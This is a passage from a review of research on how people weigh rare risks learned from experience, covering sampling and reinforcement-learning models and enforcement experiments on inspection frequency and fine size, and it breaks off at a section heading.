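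In 2004, the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, which suggested that people forget or discount earlier outcomes. In the pooled data, Wulff and colleagues found the same tendency only when people decided for themselves when to stop. When the experimenter set the number of draws, early and late outcomes predicted choices equally well. Forgetting should have affected both groups, so a more likely explanation is that people stop sampling when the latest outcomes have convinced them which option to choose.

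### Overweighting that survives experience

Samplers can give a rare event less weight than readers do and still give it too much. For example, readers might choose as if a 10% risk were 19%, and samplers as if it were 14%. Comparing the two groups' choices is therefore not enough to show that samplers underweight rare events, so researchers have to estimate the decision weights themselves.

Estimates of this kind conflict. Wulff and colleagues tabulated 32 analyses of decisions from experience. Twelve found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and three found overweighting that was milder than among people who read the odds. One found nearly accurate weights, and two were inconclusive.

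Glöckner and colleagues (2016) reported a reversed gap, in which people who had sampled outcomes overweighted rare events more than people who had read the odds. They used a parameter that equals 1 when sensitivity to probability is undistorted and falls further below 1 the more people overweight rare events. In three new experiments it was 0.73, 0.96 and 0.65 for readers and 0.55, 0.55 and 0.42 for samplers. But their reanalysis of an earlier study showed the usual gap, with 0.59 for readers and 0.91 for samplers. Another team analysed the samplers in that earlier study and concluded that they *underweighted* rare events.

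The type of problem probably explains part of this disagreement. Glöckner and colleagues' study and one other supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options in the pooled data, and the gap is small in such problems. Wulff and colleagues fitted decision weights to each type separately and found that samplers overweighted rare events when both options were risky, but weighted them roughly accurately when one option was certain. They advised caution about these estimates, but the estimates suggest that the reversed gap may be weak evidence about a choice between a sure cost of complying and a risky violation.

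Averaging can also make people seem to underweight a risk that they would overweight. Aydogan and Gao (2016) explain how in *Are Black Swans Really Ignored?*, the working paper that became *Experience and rationality under risk*. Suppose that everybody gives a 10% risk a weight of 0.15 and a 20% risk a weight of 0.19. In the running example, violating is attractive if the weight on getting caught is below about 0.091, so everyone who reads that the risk is 10% will comply. Now suppose that people learn from five violations each, and that half are never caught and half are caught once. The first half give detection no weight and the second half give it 0.19, so the average is 0.095. A researcher who knows only that the true risk is 10% will conclude from this average that people slightly underweight it, and will see half of them break the rule. Yet all of them would overweight a 10% risk if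 they had observed that rate.

To avoid this problem, Aydogan and Gao had students in Rotterdam draw all 20 balls from an urn before choosing. They measured how much each of the 88 students in the analysis valued different sums of money. They then offered each student a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, set so that someone who weighted the probabilities accurately would find the two equally attractive. A student who chose the gamble was therefore overweighting the chance of the larger prize, and one who chose the sure amount was underweighting it.

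Readers gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as is usual. Samplers showed a milder version of this bias, and their choices did not differ significantly from accurate weighting at probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.9 or 0.95. Learning from experience seemed to reduce the bias without reversing it. But the experiment had only about 44 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest tendency to underweight small probabilities, and one statistical measure leaned toward underweighting at 0.1.

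Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the possible causes. They assigned 198 people to five groups and changed one feature at a time. One group read the odds. Another turned over all 40 cards in a deck, knew it was the whole deck, and could check a record of the cards while choosing. A third group did the same without the record, which tested memory. A fourth had the record but did not know they had seen the whole deck, which tested their attitude to unknown odds. The last group saw only 18 of the 40 cards, so their samples could not match the true odds.

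The overall gap was 9.35 points, almost the same as in the pooled data. Each change moved choices in the expected direction, but only seeing the rare event too seldom had a statistically significant effect on its own. People who had seen the whole deck generally still gave rare events too much weight. Fox and Hadar had argued something close to this 14 years earlier.

The group without a record is a partial exception. For a 10% chance of winning £16, the median decision weight was 0.186 among readers, 0.145 among people with the record and 0.065 among people without it. With about 40 people in each group, the last figure was not reliably different from the true 0.1. The contrast was clearest for the rarest prize, which had a probability of 0.025. Its weight was 0.096 among readers and 0.019 among people without a record. These figures are consistent with the idea that people rely on the few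 outcomes they can recall, and real violators seldom keep a tally.

### How much ten violations can tell a person

Even an accurate sample leaves a person less certain of a probability than being told it does. Someone caught once in ten violations has observed a detection rate of 0.1, but the true rate could easily be 0.05 or 0.2. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argued that this difference in certainty accounts for part of the gap, even when the observed and stated rates match.

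They measure it with what they call statistical confidence. In the running example, this is the probability, given what a person has observed, that violating has a higher expected value than complying. Violating has the higher expected value if the true detection probability is below 1/11. A reader who knows that the detection probability is 0.1 can be certain that complying is better, so the statistical confidence in violating is 0.

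The calculation for someone caught once in ten violations depends on what they believed beforehand. Klingebiel and Zhu assume that the person initially considered every probability of being caught equally likely. After *k* catches in *n* violations, the person's updated beliefs then follow a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. With one catch in ten, the chance that the true probability is below 1/11 is about 26%. With no catches in ten, it is about 65%, and a risk-neutral person who reasoned this way would not be making a mistake by continuing to violate. These results depend on the assumed prior beliefs, and someone who thought from the start that inspectors were rare would be more confident in violating in both cases.

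Klingebiel and Zhu tested the argument in two experiments, with 214 students at a European university and 299 online workers in the United States. One group sampled outcomes for themselves, a second saw a record of someone else's sample, and a third read the same proportions stated as exact probabilities. The second group had to infer the odds but had not experienced the outcomes, so the design separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of experience.

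The odds of a choice that looked like underweighting were 1.58 times as high among people who drew the sample themselves as among people who read exact probabilities (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.26). About a third of this gap came from the difference between seeing a sample record and reading exact probabilities. The rest came from the difference between drawing the sample and seeing the record. The odds were 1.36 times as high among people who drew the sample as among those who saw the record, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.95).

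The main analysis excluded anyone who had not seen both outcomes of the risky option, because they had no rare event to weight. In law enforcement, the same rule would exclude every violator who had never been caught, so the results apply to those caught at least once, who are a minority when detection is rare.

Unequal confidence also cannot explain a gap among people who know they have seen every ball or card. Barron and Ursino found an 18-point gap among such people. Cubitt and colleagues found no significant gap when people also had a complete record in front of them. The two experiments used different gambles and measured choices differently, so the record may not explain why their results differ.

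## 2008 to 2023: models in which people recall a few past outcomes

Sampling error shrinks as experience grows. With a detection probability of 0.1, about 19 in 20 people who see the results of 400 violations will observe a detection rate between 7% and 13%. If people choose according to everything they have seen, long experience should remove most of the underweighting. But Barron and Erev's participants made 400 choices and still took the 10% risk of losing 32 most of the time, and so did the 11 participants whose own records were close to the true odds.

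One explanation, the hypothesis of reliance on small samples, is that people remember many past outcomes but consult only a few each time they choose. Erev and Haruvy (2008), in *Learning and the Economics of Small Decisions*, reviewed research on learning in humans and other animals and argued that models of this kind capture the main results. If they are right, sampling error persists however long people play, because each choice draws on a new small sample of memories, which is as likely to miss the rare event after 400 rounds as after 40.

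### Five memories of breaking the rule

If a person recalls *k* violations at random, the chance that none of them was caught is (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the detection probability. Erev points out in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that this chance is above one half whenever *k* is below log(0.5)/log(1 − *p*). The limit is 6.6 memories when *p* is 0.1, 13.5 when it is 0.05, and 69 when it is 0.01. Whether a sample counts as small therefore depends on how rare detection is. Even 50 memories are a small sample if the authorities catch one violation in a hundred, because the person will more likely than not recall no catches.

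In the running example, complying always pays 0, so violating looks better when the recalled violations paid more than 0 on average. If a person recalls up to 10 violations, this happens only when none of them was caught, because even nine gains of 1 do not make up for one loss of 10. The chance that violating looks better is therefore 0.9^*k* for *k* memories, or 59% for five. If the number of memories varies between choices and is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, the average chance is about 61%.

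Recalling more violations helps slowly and unevenly. Violating looks better 35% of the time with 10 memories, but 66% of the time with 12, because eleven gains outweigh a single loss. With 100 memories, the figure is still 45%. It falls to 16% only with about a thousand memories, because violating is just slightly worse than complying in this example.

The policy matters more. The next table keeps the expected value of violating at −0.1 and the number of memories at five.

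| Detection probability | Loss when caught | Chance that violating looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 41% |

Violating looks better if at most two of the five remembered outcomes are catches when the detection probability is 0.5, and unless all five are when it is 0.9. A risk-neutral person who knew the odds would comply under all four policies. Someone who relies on five memories violates more often as detection gets rarer. Raising the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts violations by 36 percentage points, twice as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9. Many violations remain even when detection is very frequent, because the penalty is then so small that the gain from one undetected violation outweighs four penalties.

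### The sampling and weighting model

Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) set out a fuller version, the sampling and weighting model, in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* and used it to simulate enforcement policies. The model describes each choice in four steps.

1. The person either explores, which means choosing at random, or exploits what they know. In an experiment with *T* rounds, the probability of exploring on round *t* is ε^((*t* − 1)/(*t* + *T*^δ)), where ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. In a 100-round experiment, this is 100% on the first round, 35% on the tenth and 13% on the last.
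2. A person who exploits draws a sample of between one and nine past rounds, with each size equally likely. The latest round is always in the sample. The others come at random from all earlier rounds, and the same round can come up more than once.
3. The person values each option at 0.25 times its average over all past rounds plus 0.75 times its average in the sample.
4. The person chooses the option with the higher value.

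After many rounds of the running example, the overall average payoff from violating is about −0.1. If the sample contains no catch, the value of violating is 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.725, and the person violates. If the sample has five rounds and one catch, the sample average is −1.2, the value of violating is −0.925, and the person complies. The overall average rarely changes the decision at these payoffs, so the model predicts about the same rate of violation as the simple calculation, 60% once the random choices are included.

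The overall average matters when the fine is very large. If people relied on the sample alone, someone who recalled five violations, all undetected, would violate again however large the fine. In the full model, this person complies once the overall average falls below −3, because 0.25 × (−3) cancels 0.75 × 1. If the chance of detection is 0.1, this requires a loss of more than 39. A loss above 9 would deter a risk-neutral person who knew the odds, so with these parameter values, deterring someone with five undetected violations in mind through the size of the fine alone takes more than four times that loss.

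### What people do after a catch

The second step of the model also predicts what people do in the round right after a catch. Their sample must include that catch, which almost always makes violating look worse than complying in a sample of nine or fewer rounds. The model therefore predicts that they will violate only when they happen to explore, which is less than 10% of the time by the middle of a 100-round experiment.

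People do not behave like this. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people online and gave each of them one of four problems, for 100 rounds with full feedback. At least 25 people faced a problem with exactly the payoffs of the running example. In 71% of their choices, they picked the option equivalent to violating. The table shows how often they picked it on the next round, depending on their previous choice and what the risky option had just paid.

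| Choice on the last round | Risky option gained 1 | Risky option lost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 78% | 67% |
| Safe option | 48% | 58% |

People who had just lost 10 were somewhat more likely to stop. But people who had played safe and watched the risky option lose 10 also became more likely to switch, in their case to the risky option. Nevo and Erev had described this tendency in 2012 as "surprise triggers change", meaning that an unexpected outcome makes people switch even when it confirms that their last choice was right. The two reactions nearly cancel out. Weighted by how often people chose each option, the figures imply a violation rate of about 64% right after a catch and 69% after any other round.

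The sampling and weighting model can thus predict the average rate of violation closely but the next choice after a punishment badly. Several later models in this family drop the rule that the latest round is always in the sample and draw every memory at random. When five memories are drawn at random from a long record, one new punishment has little effect on the next choice, which is closer to what people did.

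*Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) presents pooled data from 128 people in two earlier experiments, one of them Nevo and Erev's. Participants chose 100 times, with full feedback, between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare large gain or loss. Their sensitivity to the rare outcome was lowest three rounds after it occurred, then rose to a peak 11 to 16 rounds after it. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect. Horowitz and Plonsky's participants were also least sensitive three rounds after the rare outcome and became more sensitive long afterwards. The language models in the same study did not show this pattern.

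In the running example, people are most willing to violate about three rounds after a catch and most cautious after a dozen or so rounds, when the catch should have faded from memory. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, found that rare losses produce this wavy pattern only with full feedback, when people also see what would have happened had they chosen differently. With partial feedback, the hot-stove effect interferes. The pattern is therefore more likely among train passengers than among taxpayers.

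### Looking for similar occasions

Poor memory does not explain the wave, because someone with a poor memory would react most strongly to the latest outcome, and less as it faded. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, proposed that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one and choose what worked best on those. The sample is small because few occasions are similar enough, and a long record helps little if most of it seems irrelevant.

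People can use recent outcomes, among other things, to judge which past rounds are similar to the current one. In Erev's example, one option pays −1, −1, −1, +2 over and over, while the alternative always pays 0. After 15 rounds, the first option has lost an average of 0.4 a round. But its last three outcomes were −1, and every earlier run of three −1s was followed by +2, so most people would choose it next. They would be right to rely on only the three rounds that followed those earlier runs. A driver who notices that the inspector comes on Fridays is also relying on a few similar past cases.

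When outcomes are random, the same habit produces underweighting. Erev and Marx calculate this for the payoffs in the running example. Suppose someone about to make a 64th choice looks for earlier rounds that followed the same three results as the most recent ones. If the last three violations all went unpunished, there are many such rounds, because the probability of three unpunished violations in a row is 0.9³, or 73%. If one of the last three led to a catch, there are only about five, because any particular sequence with one catch has a probability of 0.9² × 0.1, or about 8%.

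| Last three results of violating | Similar past rounds, on average | Chance that violating looks better |
|---|---|---|
| No catch | 44.0 | 49.5% |
| Catch three rounds ago | 4.7 | 59.3% |
| Catch two rounds ago | 4.8 | 59.1% |
| Catch on the last round | 4.8 | 60.2% |

Seeing someone get caught makes people slightly more willing to violate in the next few rounds, by about 10 percentage points. They recall the few earlier times when somebody had just been caught, and most of those times no catch followed. After three rounds without a catch, they again compare the present with a much larger set of memories, which gives a more accurate picture of the risk. An inspector would therefore gain little from one visible catch in the next few rounds.

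This simple rule cannot produce the whole wave. If only the last three results counted, sensitivity would return to normal on the fourth round and stay there, but people become more cautious for another ten rounds or so. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev therefore added the assumption that people sometimes respond to trends. The number of outcomes that fits best can also differ. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, got the best fit to a different set of results by defining similarity with the last four outcomes. They were studying why people keep up a habit for longer after rewards stop if the rewards had been occasional. People used to occasional rewards remember earlier unrewarded stretches that ended.

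The similarity explanation is consistent with Szollosi and colleagues' finding that many participants believe random outcomes follow a pattern. But researchers dispute how much perceived patterns affect how often people take risks overall. *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, a reply to a 2020 paper by Plonsky and Teodorescu, defends the view that people vary their choices because they are unsure what they prefer. It cites a high correlation between how much people varied their choices in an experiment and how much they diversified in a later one-off decision. Plonsky and Teodorescu had pointed to an apparent wave in the same data. Both sides could be partly right, since a search for patterns might change when people take a risk without much changing how often.

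### Other ways to learn from the same record

Several simpler accounts also predict that experienced people will neglect a rare penalty. One is that they choose whatever did best on the last round. In the running example, a person following this rule would violate on 90% of rounds and comply only on the round after a catch. The rule matched 67% of choices in Horowitz and Plonsky's version of the problem. A second rule, repeating any choice that just paid off and otherwise switching, matched 68%. Both did worse than a rule of always violating, which would have matched 71%.

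Another possibility is that people average everything they have seen. They would eventually learn the true odds, and most would comply. This averaging rule matched only 46% of choices, worse than a coin toss. It did better in the problems without rare events, so people's choices reflect their longer record in some settings.

Reinforcement learning lies between these extremes. In the version that Spektor and Wulff (2021) defend in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, a person keeps a single running value for each option and updates it after every outcome:

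new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest outcome.

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, only the latest outcome counts. If α is 0.16, an outcome from ten rounds ago still has about a fifth of its original weight. For someone with α at 0.16 and a long clean record, violating has a value of 1. One catch lowers the value to 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−10) = −0.76. Four clean rounds later it is above 0 again, so this person would comply four times and then go back to violating. The model's main appeal is that a person needs to remember only one number per option, while a sampling model requires them to store a long list of past outcomes and then ignore most of it.

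Spektor and Wulff tested it on data that Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues had published in 2020. In those experiments, 246 online workers chose repeatedly among three options with full feedback. One was fairly safe. A moderately risky one paid 2 minus a tax, with a 3% chance of losing 20 instead. A very risky one paid 1.5, untaxed, with a 6% chance of losing 20. On most rounds, the moderately risky option paid more than the very risky one when the tax was 0.4, but less when it was 0.8. Some people responded to the higher tax by moving to the very risky option. In the group whose safe option paid 0.6, the rate of accidents (losses of 20) implied by their choices rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

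Reinforcement learning predicted the average choices in these experiments about as well as the best sampling models and much better than a model that averages all past outcomes. When Spektor and Wulff fitted the reinforcement learning model to each person separately, the learning rates fell into two clusters. About 64% of people had a rate of 0.15 or less, which means they took many past rounds into account. Another 32% had a rate of 0.85 or more and relied on the last round or two. This second group became more cautious right after an accident, but the effect was gone one round later. They averaged 3.1 accidents under the two positive tax levels, compared with 1.8 in the other group. If this is correct, most people learn reasonably well and a reckless minority produces much of the underweighting, so an enforcer might do better to target that minority.

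Spektor and Wulff also questioned whether the samples were small, because the sampling models in the original study needed between 24 and 47 memories to fit the data. That would be a large sample if the chance of detection were 10%. If the chance of an accident is 3%, however, a sample of 24 has a 48% chance of containing no accidents.

Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, replied by comparing a model that kept a running value with one that averaged a random sample of past rounds. They gave both models the same rule for turning values into choices, with the same allowance for random error. They fitted each model to a person's choices at some tax levels and used it to predict that person's choices at another. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%).

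The sampling model also better predicted the effect of the latest outcome. People were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just given the best payoff. The sampling model predicted a similar figure, while the running-value model predicted 41 points. The running-value model also implied that people would fall into two separate groups according to how they reacted to the last round, but they did not. The supposed minority with almost no memory may therefore be a product of that model. People tend to repeat their last choice, and Erev, Cohen and Yakobi showed in simulations that this habit distorts the running-value model's estimates far more than the sampling model's.

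The sampling model predicted choices better than the running-value model. Its score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.41 for the option a person chose, compared with 0.36 for the running-value model and 0.33 for guessing among three options. Individual choices are hard to predict, and neither model does much better than guessing under a tax it has not been fitted to.

### Weights or memories

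Prospect theory is a different kind of rival. A researcher can fit a weighting curve to people's choices and conclude that, after experience, they give a 10% risk a weight of 0.05. The curve may describe the choices well without explaining how people make them. In *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025) note that researchers commonly use such curves to model risky choice, and look for another explanation in how people sample.

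The two approaches predict different effects of a larger fine. If being caught always has a weight of 0.05, violating is attractive as long as the loss is below 19, so doubling the loss from 10 to 20 would make people comply. If people consult only five memories, doubling the loss would have no effect, because 59% of samples contain no catch at either level. The sampling and weighting model falls in between, with violating attractive until the loss reaches 39. A good fit at one level of fines therefore does little to distinguish these models, even though they have very different implications for enforcement.

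Relying on a few memories also does not have to produce underweighting. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* presents a model in which people estimate an option's value from a small number of possible outcomes, but extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their frequency warrants. It argues that a rational person with little time should think of the outcomes that matter most, even if this introduces some bias. If catches in the running example came to mind at three times their true rate and people did not correct for this, only 17% of five-memory samples would be free of catches, and most people would comply. The underweighting in the small-sample models therefore depends on the further assumption that a catch is no more memorable than an uneventful violation. That may be reasonable for a loss of a few points on a screen, but it is harder to accept for an arrest.

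### One explanation for opposite mistakes

*Contradictory Deviations From Maximization* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2023) makes the most ambitious case that people rely on small samples of past outcomes. It starts from the observation that people seem to make opposite mistakes in different settings. For example, many investors put too little money in stocks, which suggests that they avoid risk, but they also diversify too little, which suggests that they seek it. Erev, Ert and colleagues produced six pairs of contradictory mistakes in a single setting by changing only the payoffs, which challenges the usual explanation that each setting triggers its own bias.

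Erev and Marx describe one of the experiments, in which people chose for 100 rounds between a sure 0 and two risky options with similar expected returns. People chose the sure 0 12% of the time when the risky options tended to do well at different times, and 34% of the time when they tended to do well at the same time. The difference can be explained if people recall only a few past outcomes. In a small sample, at least one risky option will usually look good if the two do well at different times, but both will often look bad if they rise and fall together.

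The same reasoning could apply to a driver who knows two streets where parking is illegal, each with a detection probability of 0.1. If one inspector covers both streets on the same days, 59% of five-day samples show no tickets. If the inspector visits only one street at a time, at least one street is free of tickets in 85% of samples. A driver who relied on five memories would park illegally more often under the second schedule, although the risk on each street is the same. None of these studies tested this prediction, which a model with a single decision weight for a 10% risk would miss.

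Erev, Ert and colleagues also compared models on 120 new problems in a preregistered study. The best predictions came from what they call wide sampling models, which assume that people can recall outcomes from any point in their experience. These models predicted choices much better than classical models, including prospect theory. Small-sample models had also won four earlier competitions to predict people's choices. Erev and his collaborators ran several of these competitions and wrote most of the papers in favour of the hypothesis. However, they had originally designed the competitions to compare models with running values, which is some reassurance.

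The researchers were surprised that their predictions got worse when they assumed that each person recalls the same number of past outcomes in every task. The number seems to vary by task, even for one person. This counts against Spektor and Wulff's suggestion that people can be sorted into careful and short-sighted types, because someone who neglects the risk of a parking ticket may recall more past outcomes when judging the risk of a tax audit.

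### Where small samples fit badly

The random-sampling model predicts choices best when the odds are stable and no pattern is easy to see. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi describe an option that loses 1 on four rounds and gains 4 on every fifth, while the alternative always pays 0. By round 100, almost anyone would choose the first option when the gain is due, but the model, with parameters from the tax experiments, predicts that only 29% would. The model would have the same problem with an inspector who kept to a fixed timetable, because violators would learn the timetable. The similarity explanation can account for such cases, but Erev and Marx concede that it makes no testable predictions by itself, because people could judge similarity in very many ways.

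The model also works poorly when the environment changes. Participants who look for patterns in random outcomes too readily believe that the odds are shifting. Yet Erev notes that in experiments where the situation does change in response to what people do, they tend to pay too little attention to the change. He calls this a puzzle and does not claim to solve it. These models are therefore an unreliable guide to how quickly drivers would notice if a city doubled its patrols.

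The random-sampling model also predicts too little habit. In two of the groups in the tax experiments, people repeated their last choice about 80% of the time, while the model predicted between 58% and 71%. In the model, people draw new memories for every choice, so they switch more often than real people do. Compliance outside experiments is probably even more habitual, since few drivers reconsider every day whether to pay for parking.

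Early outcomes also seem to influence people more than they would if people sampled equally from all their past outcomes. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* reports that people who had early losses remained cautious afterwards, though less so as they saw more outcomes. A long run of early experience had no stronger lasting effect than a short one. A driver who gets a ticket in the first week in a new city may therefore keep paying for parking for longer than these models predict, even if tickets turn out to be rare.

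## 2002 to 2021: experiments with inspections and fines

Two policies are matched if they have the same expected penalty but one imposes small fines frequently and the other imposes large fines rarely. If people who learn from experience consult only a few past outcomes, they should break a rule less often under the policy with frequent, small fines. Several experiments bear on this prediction, but some of them changed the expected penalty along with the frequency of punishment.

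### A notice at once, a penalty perhaps later

Punishing violations both often and immediately usually costs too much. In *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002) proposed a cheaper substitute called "bad lottery immediate punishment". The enforcer tells violators immediately that the violation was seen, but penalizes them later, if at all. For example, a city could put a notice on every illegally parked car its inspectors see, then draw one notice in fifty for a fine.

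Suppose inspectors spot half of all violations and one notice in fifty leads to a fine. The detection probability, which counts only punished violations, is then 0.01, so the expected penalty of 1.1 in the running example requires a fine of 110. Without notices, someone who relies on five memories would violate 95% of the time. If people treat each notice as a loss equal to its expected cost of 2.2, they in effect face a fine of 2.2 for half of their violations, and the model predicts that they would violate 50% of the time.

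The proposal depends on people continuing to fear the notices. About two in three drivers who collect twenty notices will never have paid a fine, and they may conclude that notices are harmless. They would then neglect the rare fine as they did before. The scheme saves money by processing fewer penalties, but it does not reduce the cost of spotting violations, which is the cost Becker wanted to avoid.

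Erev and colleagues also cite Perry, Erev and Haruvy for evidence that people underweight punishment more as it becomes less likely, which is what the small-sample models predict.

### Punishing the first violations

In their 2010 paper on gentle enforcement, Erev and colleagues considered an enforcer who can punish only *M* of *N* potential violators. Obeying the rule costs *C*, and the fine *F* is larger than *C*. If the enforcer spreads punishments evenly, a lone violator is certain to be fined, but the risk falls to *M*/*N* when everyone violates. A fine of at least *C* × *N*/*M* deters rational people in both situations. With a smaller fine, universal obedience and universal violation are both stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

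The main example has four people and one punishment per round. Violating saves 2, and the fine is 3. Someone who violates alone saves 2 and pays 3. If all four violate, each still saves 2 but pays the fine only a quarter of the time, or 0.75 on average. It would take a fine of 8 to rule out the outcome where everyone violates.

In their alternative, the enforcer announces that it will punish the first *M* violators. Nobody then wants to be the first to break the rule, even if the fine is only slightly larger than the saving. This reasoning assumes that people know the policy and choose one after another, each seeing what the others have done.

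Erev and colleagues tested whether the policy also works on people who know none of this. They had 80 undergraduates, in groups of four, choose between two unmarked buttons for 200 rounds. The left button always paid 1. The right button, which counted as breaking the rule, paid 3, or 0 if the violation was punished. Nobody told the students there was a rule, and they saw only their own payoffs. In half the groups, the computer punished one violator per round, chosen at random. In the other half, it punished the group's first 200 violations. Both policies allowed up to 200 punishments per group.

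| | One punishment per round | First 200 violations punished |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that broke the rule | 67% | 8% |
| Average violations per group | 536 | 56 |
| Punishments per group | more than 190 | 56 |

The policy that punished every early violation needed less than a third as many punishments, because the students stopped violating long before the 200 ran out. But the two policies also gave violators different average payoffs. With one punishment per round, a violation had roughly a 36% chance of being punished, so the right button paid about 1.9 on average, while the left button paid 1. When the computer punished every violation, the right button paid nothing. Students in both conditions mostly chose the button that paid more, so underweighting isn't needed to explain the result.

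The experiment shows that an enforcer can get people to comply without explaining the policy to them, but the enforcer must be able to use its resources early. In the opening rounds, the computer could punish all four members of a group at once, in effect borrowing punishments from later rounds. A parking authority with one inspector cannot use next month's working hours today, though it could hire temporary staff for the first few weeks of a new rule.

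The enforcer also needs enough resources to keep punishing until people have learned. Erev and colleagues simulated the same game with the sampling and weighting model, the small-sample model described earlier. With 20 punishments in total, the simulated players violated 83% of the time when punishment came first and 89% of the time when the enforcer spread it evenly. With 60 punishments, they violated 32% of the time when punishment came first and still 89% when it was spread evenly.

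### When inspectors miss most violations

The laboratory computer detected every violation, which few inspectors can do. Erev and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which the enforcer noticed only some violations. They raised the fine to compensate, so the probability of detection multiplied by the fine was always 3. The table shows the percentage of choices that broke the rule.

| Detection probability | Fine | At most one punishment per round | Every detected violation punished, up to 200 |
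|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 60% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 80% | 11% |

The last column shows the results of a simulated test of matched policies. In every row, violating saves 2 and costs 3 on average, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would always comply. The simulated players violated about five times as often when the probability of detection was 0.1 as when it was 0.9.

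Violations changed in the opposite direction when the enforcer could punish only one person per round, probably because of the limit itself. If all four players violate and the enforcer detects every violation, three of them still escape punishment. If it detects only one violation in ten, it will seldom detect two in the same round, so violators face nearly the same expected fine as they would without the limit. The advantage of punishing early violations shrinks to 6 percentage points at a detection probability of 0.1 for two reasons, only one of which involves how people learn.

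Erev and colleagues concluded that prompt, mild punishment loses its advantage when the detection probability is below 0.3. They got this threshold from a model built on the assumption that people rely on small samples, so the threshold is not independent evidence that real people do.

### Proctors and seating maps

Erev and colleagues ran a field experiment on exam cheating, which is easier to see than most violations. Their university had tried to prevent cheating by threatening severe penalties, which were rare and came long after the exam. To support the threat, proctors drew a map of where each student sat. They usually did this at the start of the exam, which kept them busy just when students might first try to look at a neighbour's paper.

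The researchers selected seven undergraduate courses whose final exams took place in two rooms. In one room, chosen at random, they told the proctors to draw the map 50 minutes into the exam. In the other, the proctors drew it at the beginning. The researchers changed nothing else. They assumed that proctors with no other task would respond to early attempts at cheating with a stern look or a warning.

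After each exam, students rated how much cheating there had been compared with other exams. The average rating was lower in the late-map room in all seven courses. Across the courses, it averaged about 1.63 in the late-map room and 2.15 in the other room. The largest difference was between 1.50 and 2.25, and the smallest was between 1.63 and 1.81, in an open-book exam. If the timing made no difference, the late-map room would have the lower rating in all seven courses in only one of 128 such experiments, on average.

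These were students' impressions, and nobody counted how many people cheated. Students may notice less cheating when someone is watching them, or assume that an attentive proctor is preventing it. The researchers also didn't record how often the proctors stepped in, so the warnings may have mattered less than the proctor's visible attention. Erev and Marx later wrote that proctors were asked to concentrate on moving to the front row any students who looked around, but the original instructions changed only the timing of the map. The university could still impose its severe penalties in both rooms, so the experiment tested adding early attention to those penalties, not replacing them with small ones.

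### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) directly compared matched policies in four studies, reported in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*. The studies had 816 participants in total, some students and others recruited online.

The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants had many chances to earn more money by reporting a false result. In the first stage nobody checked their answers, which showed how often each person cheated without enforcement. Before the second stage, the experimenters said they would check a random sample of answers and impose a fine for each false one they found. One group then faced frequent checks with small fines, and another rare checks with large fines.

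When the expected penalty was the same, participants cheated less with frequent checks and small fines than with rare checks and large fines. This difference was larger when inspections were rarer and disappeared at moderate inspection rates. The American Technion Society reports that where inspectors check fewer than 10% of violations, raising the rate by several percentage points can drastically reduce cheating.

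The five-memory model predicts roughly this pattern. With the expected value of violating again fixed at −0.1, raising the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the predicted violation rate from 95% to 77%. But the rate is slightly higher at 0.25 (63%) than at 0.1 (59%). At 0.25, most samples of five memories include being caught, but the fine is so small that the gains from four undetected violations outweigh one fine. More frequent inspection therefore stops reducing violations once people can usually remember a fine, unless the enforcer also keeps the fine large.

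In one version, Teodorescu and colleagues announced the size of the fine in advance, but not how often they would check. Frequent small fines still worked better than rare large ones. The announcement matters because, without it, participants facing rare checks would have been far more likely than the others not to know how large the fine was, having never been fined. Many real rules also state the fine in advance, such as parking restrictions with the fine printed on the sign. The researchers argue that a heavy fine deters people at first, but the deterrence wears off because people recall only a few past occasions, which seldom include the fine.

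Frequent checks had the greatest advantage among people who had cheated most in the first stage. This is useful to an enforcer, since those people presumably also commit most of the violations. It is weaker evidence about how deterrence works, because someone who rarely cheats without enforcement has little cheating to cut back and will seldom do anything that an inspector could punish.

These studies also do not show whether people saw too few fines or gave too little weight to the fines they saw. Participants did not know the inspection rate, so a run without fines could have led them to underestimate it. To separate these causes, researchers must tell people the rate or show them when and why a penalty falls, as later experiments did.

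### When participants can read the odds

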